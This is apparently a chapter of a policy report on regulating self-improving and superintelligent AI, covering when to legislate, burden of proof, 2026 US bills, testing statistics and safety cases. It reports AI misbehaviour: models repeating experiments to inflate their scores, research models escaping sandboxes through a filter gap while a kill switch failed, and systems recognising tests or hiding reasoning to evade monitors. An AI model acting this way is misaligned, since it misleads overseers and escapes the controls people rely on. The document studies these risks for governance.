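Whether the legislature should wait therefore also depends on which forecast it accepts. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the early law's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, so the legislature should wait even if it expects no warning. At 10%, it should wait only if it is fairly sure of getting a warning.

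The original example leaves out false alarms. A legislature that passed the late law whenever something frightening happened would often lose 10 units for no benefit. The example also represents a warning as a single event that everybody understands. In practice, a sign has to appear, people have to recognise it, and the legislature has to pass a law before the danger arrives. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, *q* is only 12.5%, and the legislature should act now.

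Entrenchment has the opposite effect. If the early law is so hard to repeal that it causes a loss of 7 units instead of 5, the expected loss rises to 31, and the legislature would do better never to act. The example also assumes that nothing the legislature does now can change *q*, although some laws exist mainly to produce warnings.

### The case for waiting

The law professor John McGinnis argued in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) that there was an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at that time. He thought regulators could not tell which lines of research would lead to an existential threat, so their rules would hold back AI in general. He considered the threats neither imminent nor probable, which made the dangerous research even harder to identify. He added that national rules might strengthen rogue nations and that nobody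 could verify compliance with an international ban. He wanted governments to subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, because this work would also add to knowledge of the possible dangers.

McGinnis's point about the difficulty of identifying dangerous research is a strong objection to a law that bans particular lines of research. It is weaker against a law that makes developers test every very large model, since the regulator doesn't have to know beforehand which models are dangerous. It also counts against his own proposal, because an official who can't recognise dangerous research can't be sure of subsidising only safe research. McGinnis could reply that a wasted subsidy does less harm than a mistaken ban, but a subsidy could also speed up the development of a dangerous system, which would be worse than wasting the money.

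His judgement that the threats were not imminent came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, favours waiting, and his reasons don't depend on superintelligence being far away. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%.

Ball thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the people want. He also fears path dependency, meaning that early choices limit later ones. His example is open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. He worries that a few AI companies could become so rich that the public can't hold them in check, and he thinks open models might spread that power more widely. A law aimed at rogue AI could make it harder to release open models and so strengthen those companies. Ball admits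 that open models might turn out to be a terrible idea, but he argues that nobody knows enough about the technology or its economics to take big steps yet.

Reacting works well when a product's first victims alert everyone else, but after an extinction nobody would be left to react. Ball partly accepts this. He says governments are best placed to deal with catastrophic risks, and that markets and insurance may not handle very unlikely ones efficiently. In government he worked on rules that make companies screen synthetic DNA orders for attempts to make a virus. A customer can get round the screening by splitting an order into pieces too short to check, but Ball is content with several imperfect defences, including intelligence work and monitoring for outbreaks.

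His own position has also changed with the evidence. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after he was impressed by "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. Someone who values keeping options open should respond to evidence this way, but it helps only if the evidence arrives before the disaster.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that useful policy on superintelligence can come only after AGI is in wide use. Until then, he thinks, politicians won't listen to proposals on the necessary scale, and nobody can see how AGI will lead to superintelligence. Small technical details could lead to completely different futures, so a policy designed today would probably address the wrong problems. He says most of the specific proposals so far have turned out not to apply.

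His argument holds only if some time passes between AGI and superintelligence. He expects the gap to last years, because deploying AGI and building more computing capacity will take time, and researchers may need new breakthroughs. He acknowledges that the argument fails in a rapid intelligence explosion. In Bengio's scenario, where copies of an AI researcher produce a superintelligence within months, a legislature that began work when AGI arrived would probably be too late.

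Leicht also expects the gap to be a terrible time to make laws. AGI could take many office jobs and provoke a harsh political reaction. Countries without access to it might feel threatened and start wars, and officials might not understand what was happening. He compares the period to the construction of Italy's Vajont dam in the 1960s, when engineers under pressure to ignore early warnings went ahead with the project, and thousands died.

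So he wants governments to prepare before AGI arrives. They could study how to soften its effects on jobs, help more countries get access to it, and hire people who understand it. This would raise *q*, because a government with competent staff is more likely to recognise a warning and act on it. But his fears about the period after AGI are also a reason to draft some laws beforehand, perhaps as rules whose heavier duties begin only at a stated threshold. Politicians dealing with mass unemployment may not have the patience to write such laws from scratch.

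### How waiting can prevent evidence

A legislature that waits for evidence before regulating AI may never get it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding a high standard of evidence can block the laws that would produce that evidence. Companies choose what to publish about their own models. For example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, in February 2023, and users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report explaining it.

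Companies can even have a legal reason not to write down the dangers they find. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who warn that an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side in court. If companies aren't required to document dangers, those that look hardest for faults may create the most evidence against themselves.

A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed during its tenth launch in 1986. The earlier successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings, and a regulator who relied only on past results would have had reason to approve the tenth launch.

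Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, since those help people understand the risks.

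They list 15 goals for such rules, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine, and the United Kingdom and the United States met one each. US state laws have since filled part of the gap there. Amodei mentions transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic supported.

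The earlier example shows why process rules that impose a small burden can be worth adopting. Suppose that *q* is 10%, so that acting now has a slightly lower expected loss (29) than waiting (29.4). If a reporting duty adds half a unit of loss but raises *q* to 50%, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 27.7, including the duty's burden, which is lower than either original choice. But if the duty raises *q* only to 15%, the expected loss is about 29.6, which is higher than waiting without the duty.

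Opponents say process rules burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. Opponents also object that reports would lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how democratic government ought to work. This reply is mostly fair, but incident reports cover only what went wrong, so lawmakers would also need evidence of benefits such as new medicines and inventions.

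Process rules can also become entrenched. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. If the company sets itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he thinks unimportant ones will probably take up 95% of the effort while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Anthropic can rewrite its policy, but a statute is much harder to change.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence in AI policy with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which kept asking for more research while they fought regulation. They point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't disclose. This is a good reason to check who is asking for delay, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. The comparison is also selective, because it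 uses cases where the warnings turned out to be correct. The smoking case differs in another way, since researchers could already study millions of smokers when a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for more evidence, and no one has yet lived with a superintelligence.

The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) replies that people can sometimes foresee a disaster that has never happened before. Geologists were fairly confident that Mount St. Helens would erupt for the first time in more than a century, and they were right. But they had seen other volcanoes erupt and knew what to look for. The Center's defence of reporting rules is stronger. It argues that even if today's safety tests were useless, governments would still have reason to require analysis and reports, because those would help them write better requirements later.

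### From transparency to mandatory tests

Amodei has changed his position, but he once shared many of the worries about acting early and had mixed feelings about SB 1047. He says it was clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might someday help people make biological weapons or might itself misbehave disastrously, but it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He describes such policies as ways to "preserve optionality" and prepare to react quickly.

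By June 2026 he thought that disclosure was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities showed, in his view, that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wants independent experts to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

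The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. Mythos showed that a model could be a serious cyber threat, but a skilled hacking tool need not be hostile. Amodei says only that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". His proposal would still regulate loss of control before that danger has been shown. It may be sensible to check for several dangers while a model is already being tested, but the cyber evidence alone can't justify blocking a model over loss of control.

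Anthropic's CEO still wants to avoid acting too early. He thinks that if AI comes to threaten humanity, governments may need much stricter measures, closer to those for nuclear weapons material. For now he would only lay the foundations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. Anthropic probably could afford mandatory tests more easily than a small competitor, so legislators should also get evidence about the tests from people outside the company.

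### Whether safety work could make failures worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may do harm by postponing failures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will only help her climb higher before she falls, so she will break her neck instead of a few bones. A friend who knew this should refuse to give her the chalk.

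Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. The authors suggest defining this as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

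It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The authors present this as a puzzle because it seems absurd, and they consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will. Safety depends on people and equipment that make mistakes, and it gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause failure. But their argument is weaker if the dangerous period is short. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control superintelligence, and the chance of failure is 10% each year, they have a 35% chance of getting through the decade without a failure. Reducing the yearly chance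 to 1% raises that to 90%.

Others accept that failures will happen but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these measures depend on the same fallible people, and that some of the measures would also postpone the first failure. They concede that a measure can be good at both delaying failure and limiting damage. For example, handles fixed to a rock face would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab on the way down, so they might be worth installing even though she would climb higher before any fall.

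The remaining reply is that people should care about all the failures, not just the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village. The first successful attack will then be on the town and will kill far more people than an attack on the village would have. The police should obviously save the village anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but say that AI is different because a small disaster might lead people to prevent a large one.

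A small failure can be a warning that people learn from, so a measure that hides small failures without removing their cause may lower *q*. Cappelen and colleagues are less persuasive when they consider people who hope to learn from failure. They say that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, but this assumes that the climber learns nothing between climbs.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument that postponing an AI failure can make it worse is a good reason to combine safety measures with a duty to report near misses, which can give a warning without a disaster. It isn't a general argument against early laws. A law that stopped AI from becoming more powerful would limit the damage a later failure could do, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research as a possible consequence of their view. They also note that if there is a maximum amount of damage,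 the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. Once an AI system could kill everyone, postponing its failure would make the outcome no worse and would give people more years to live.

### Whether warnings are arriving

In February 2026 Bengio said that several concerns about AI had been "only theoretical until this year". According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he meant early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. Events later that year provided stronger evidence, though more about control than about recursive self-improvement.

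The clearest recent test of self-improvement comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips and no internet access. The goal was to match the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the researchers' paper.

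GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. This gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score. Their working notes show they recognised this would inflate the results. In one note, Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, came closer to matching it but fell short.

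The results suggest that the public models of mid-2026 could not improve AI without people. But they come from a single task, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that outsiders can't test. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, similarly reported fast progress and added that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. If that continues, a legislature waiting for a clear measurement of self-improvement may not get one in time.

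The evidence about control comes mainly from OpenAI, which paused training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which developers test a system. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the event, which involved the AI model host Hugging Face, as an autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed the slowdown to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under the company's own safety rules.

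On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment by finding a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could reach. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that a central system could now halt a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

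These escapes show that a leading developer can fail to contain its own models. They don't show that either model was hostile, since a model may break out of a test environment simply because that helps it complete a task. The escapes also count against a prediction by the Center for AI Policy, which wrote in 2024 that people had probably already seen the strongest warnings they would get before the first catastrophe. Stronger warnings arrived within two years, and people regained control each time. That supports waiting, at least for systems of this strength.

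It supports them less if nobody outside the company has to respond, because a warning that a legislature doesn't act on adds nothing to *q*. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and start again. Amodei had complained in June that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

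Anonymous sources can't show how many employees share their views, and outsiders can't examine the models that worry them. Still, OpenAI's own incidents make their fears more credible. The same sources said the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, so their warning concerns systems that are already hard to control, before anyone has built a superintelligence.

Mills and other observers also report that advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they show less of their reasoning. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, *q* depends on how capable the system is. Weak systems make mistakes that people notice, as happened in August and September, but a more capable hostile system would have a reason to hide its mistakes. If *q* were 50% for today's systems and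 10% for their successors, the legislature in the example should wait now but act before the successors arrive.

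## Who carries the burden of proof

When a regulator tests a model that can hide its mistakes, the results may be inconclusive. Somebody still has to decide whether the company can release the model, and the burden of proof determines which side loses in that situation.

A law on self-improving AI has to settle who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be (the standard of proof), and what happens when it is inconclusive (the default). Legislators can decide these separately, as Congress did for drugs. Under a 1938 US statute, a drug company had to send the Food and Drug Administration its safety evidence, but it could start selling if the agency didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required the agency's approval before any sale, so a company could no longer sell a new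 drug while the agency was undecided. Congress also raised the standard by requiring companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Under both laws, the company had to produce the evidence.

The standard of proof can matter more than who has to meet it. If a developer has to show only that a model is more likely safe than not, it can release one with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the government carries the burden but needs to show only a 1% chance of catastrophe, it can block that model and many safer ones.

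### Two errors

A regulator can err by blocking a safe model or by allowing a dangerous one. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that tests give a clear and correct answer for half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones. That leaves 5 dangerous models and 495 safe ones without a clear result. Blocking these 500 models by default would stop the 495 safe ones, while allowing them by default would let the 5 dangerous ones be released.

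If one model in 100 is dangerous, blocking is the better default when releasing a dangerous model does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If dangerous models could kill everyone, the harm is easily that great. But if only one model in 100,000 is dangerous, the harm has to be about 100,000 times as great, and the choice again depends on disputed forecasts. If better tests settled nine cases in ten, there would still be 99 safe models for each dangerous one among the rest, so the default would affect fewer models but the choice would be the same.

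Officials may also fear approving a dangerous model more than blocking a safe one, since the public would blame them if a model killed people but rarely if blocking one delayed a medicine. A company has the opposite bias, because it loses money on every blocked model while other people bear much of the harm from a dangerous one.

### The proposals of 2026

Three bills in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and points out that none would override stronger state laws.

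The MONITOR Act has the strictest default. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Independent verification organisations would examine advanced models, and a developer would need approval before releasing one. If the regulator reached no decision, the model would stay unreleased. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

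The SAFE AI Act would have the government collect much of the evidence itself. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Who carried the burden of proof would depend on how officials wrote the standards. An unclear test result would count against the developer if the standard required the model to pass, but would not stop the release if the standard required only that the developer run the test.

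The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The bill is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and invited comments on it (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

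The FRONTIER Act puts more of the burden of proof on the government. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original version, which went to committee on 23 July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents, or pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Officials would license independent verifiers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the four kinds of critical incident required no harm, but that the government could act only on large events. Trahan has since revised the bill without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers don't have to prove that a model meets one, and the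 government has to make the case for stopping it.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would make the government's task harder. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model's release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

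| Proposal | Who examines the model | What has to be shown | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Enough to win the regulator's approval | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | That the model meets federal standards | Depends on the standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | That the model is dangerous | Release |
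| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | To a judge, an imminent catastrophic risk | Release |

The main obstacle in Anthropic's draft is the word "imminent", since its threshold of fifty deaths is low compared with extinction. A hostile system might spend two years gaining money and access before it hurt anyone, so a judge could reasonably find that no harm was imminent on the day of its release. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects the meaning of that word and the burden of proof to decide how much the bill achieves. He gives Anthropic some credit because a test that a court can enforce is more useful than voluntary principles, but he warns that companies tend to propose standards they can meet.

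*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible if the current federal review already works as a licence. A presidential order of 2 June said that it created no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later steps amount to licensing anyway. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration judged models' risks by opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Under such a system, a company might want a judge involved, because it can't meet a standard that nobody will explain, and an official who can block models without giving reasons could punish it for its politics.

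Some proposals fall between licensing and leaving everything to the government. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have banned developers from deploying models without taking part in federal testing, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have had to submit their models for testing but not prove them safe. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

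### The case for putting the burden on developers

Developers know the most about their models, and, as Sachs argued, bearing the burden of proof gives firms a reason to find out more. If a model can be released when test results are inconclusive, a company gains by running few tests and keeping them vague. International law doesn't reverse the burden of proof, but a national legislature can.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. A company can't be the only source of evidence against itself, so the burden of producing evidence should at least include a duty to let outsiders investigate.

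Developers profit from creating a risk that everyone shares. Courts usually deal with this by making companies pay for the harm they cause, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But no court could collect damages after an extinction, and the damages from even a much smaller catastrophe could exceed what a company is worth. The burden of proof therefore has to apply before the harm occurs.

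Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers point to drugs and aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design meets safety rules before an airline can carry passengers in it, and officials don't have to prove that it will crash. Representative Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, similarly says AI companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

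The aircraft comparison also suggests that it matters who does the checking. US regulators delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI evaluators who rely on fees from developers could have a similar conflict of interest, even if no single fee depends on a result. The original FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

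### The case against

Aircraft and drug regulators can demand proof of safety because engineers and doctors know how to supply it, but nobody knows how to do so for superintelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that don't exist yet. A law that requires developers to pass a test nobody has invented amounts to a ban. Supporters of an open ban on superintelligence might welcome that, but legislators who voted for licensing may not have intended one.

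The same lack of tests hurts the government when it carries the burden. If no test can show that a model is safe, probably none can show that it is dangerous either, and a judge asked to block it would have little evidence to rely on. The default would therefore decide almost every case, though the missing science doesn't favor either default. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the Obernolte–Trahan bill, also says that the tests "don't exist yet", but treats this as a reason to license private verifiers who would develop them. Verifiers might well develop tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they would find it much harder to do so for a system that understands the test better than they do.

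It is also hard to decide when the proof should be due. If a developer needs approval before training a model, it has to argue about a system that doesn't exist yet. If it needs approval only after training, the proof may come too late, because a system can do harm while it is still being trained. In September, an OpenAI research model escaped from a training environment, and even a rule requiring tests before internal use might not have caught it.

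A reasonable reply is that no regulator demands strict proof. Drug companies don't have to show that a medicine will never hurt anyone, and doctors accept known side effects when the illness is worse. A law could similarly ask for good evidence that the risk is below some level. The statistics of testing show how much evidence that would take.

### What testing can show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a perfect record. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

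If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the trial shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. To show that an AI system's failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

Three million runs are easier to do with software than with patients, because testers can copy a model. A thousand copies can finish in about two days if each run takes a minute, but they need eight years if each run takes a day, and the model will be obsolete by then.

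A failure rate of one in a million may also be far too high. More than a billion people use AI, and a model that ran a billion times at that rate would fail about a thousand times. If a single failure could end humanity, a regulator might want the chance of any failure in a billion runs to be below 1%, which would require a failure rate below one in 100 billion. Showing that a model meets this standard would take 300 billion test runs without a failure, or 300 for every real run.

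All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real situations are unlike anything in the tests. The system could fail in every one of them despite three million clean test runs. Its failure rate in real use would then be one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times the bound the testers thought they had established.

With a more capable system, that untested share is likely to include the most dangerous situations. Testers can't give a model control of a real power grid to see whether it misuses that control, so they use simulations, which some models can recognise as tests. A hostile system that recognised every test could pass all three million and behave differently after release. Those passes wouldn't be independent evidence of safety, because they would all result from the same decision to behave well during tests. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug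 can't recognise a trial and change its effects.

The results also describe only the model that the testers examined. They may no longer apply if a developer retrains it, gives it new tools or runs a thousand copies as a team, and a system that improves itself would make its own test results out of date.

### Safety cases

Aviation has long faced a similar problem. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen only about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without one, or over 300,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts and argue from the design that the whole is safe.

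A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something people can check. British law made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after Piper Alpha exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are adequate, and the regulator can reject the explanation.

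For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the model won't escape and do serious harm. Three supporting claims could be that a filter will block its access to the internet, that a monitor will notice an attempt to get round the filter, and that staff can shut the run down in time. Suppose each protection fails once in a hundred attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to support each claim, or about 900 in total, whereas testing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about three million.

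The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the protections fail independently. If a model that gets past the filter has an even chance of beating each remaining protection, all three fail once in 400 attempts, which is 2,500 times as often as if they failed independently. Aircraft designers have made this mistake. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems so that it could survive the loss of any one, but in 1989 debris from an exploding engine disabled all three, and more than 100 people died at Sioux City, Iowa. A hostile AI system would be more dangerous than debris because it could look for a weakness that the protections share.

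OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026, after calling for them during its autumn pause. By November, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it required a review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. Anyone writing a safety case for the training run that led to the September escape would have had to state that the filter covered every route to the internet and that the kill switch worked, and give evidence for both. Both claims were false, and testing the switch beforehand could have shown that it didn't work.

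A safety case puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer, but it changes the default only if somebody can reject it. When OpenAI reviews its own safety cases, it is both applicant and judge. It has strong reasons to be careful, but it can also lower the standard when a competitor gets ahead. An outside regulator could make an accepted safety case a condition of a licence, which would fit a law like the MONITOR Act.

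People who write a safety case also start from the conclusion they want to reach. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for flaws in the case. METR and Redwood Research played this role when they tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

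The hardest limit to overcome is that developers have fewer sound arguments available as systems improve. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument, including that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, and that it wouldn't try. The claim of inability is the easiest to test and covers many systems today, but it would be false of a superintelligence almost by definition. Controls might hold for a while, but their designers would be less capable than the system they were trying to contain. That leaves the claim that the system wouldn't try, for which the evidence is mostly its behaviour in tests that it may recognise as tests.

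A developer could therefore write a respectable safety case for many of today's models but might be unable to write one for a superintelligence. A law that required an accepted safety case would allow those models and block a superintelligence until researchers found better evidence of a system's goals. Opponents are right that this would ban superintelligence for as long as that evidence was missing. They would still have to explain why a company should be free to launch a system when it can't give a convincing reason to think people would survive.

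## Rules tied to thresholds and capabilities

Many legislators who worry about superintelligence don't want to make developers prove that today's models are safe. They can instead adopt a conditional rule, which imposes light duties now, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and heavier duties only when a model or company reaches a stated trigger.

Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide what to measure, who measures it, what happens when a model crosses the threshold, and who can change the threshold. Suppose a law covers models that can copy themselves onto outside computers, and requires an independent laboratory to test each large model every three months. If a model succeeds in more than a tenth of its attempts, the developer has to stop using it until an inspector accepts the controls on it. A regulator can lower the one-tenth figure as tests improve, but only the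 legislature can raise it. The rule fails if the test doesn't detect the ability, if the laboratory depends on the developer for its income, if the inspector doesn't understand the controls, or if nobody updates the figure.

AI companies adopted promises of this kind, which they called if-then commitments, before legislatures did. A developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI partly followed this pattern when it slowed its training in August 2026. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend if-then rules to governments as well, because rigid rules written early are less likely to achieve their purpose.

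### Choosing a trigger

Most laws on frontier models set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from the sizes of the model and its training data. But compute doesn't measure what a model can do. A very large model may be harmless, in which case the duties begin too early.

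Rules tied to compute thresholds may also take effect too late or never, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a state-of-the-art reasoning model. Winter and Bullock point out that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a number the model uses in its calculations) for each token (a fragment of text). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so training the base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in California's current law. Nobody has shown that R1 could cause a catastrophe, and the strongest models still take far more computing. A compute threshold can therefore cover the first models with a dangerous ability, but it may miss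 models that reach the same ability with less computing a year or two later.

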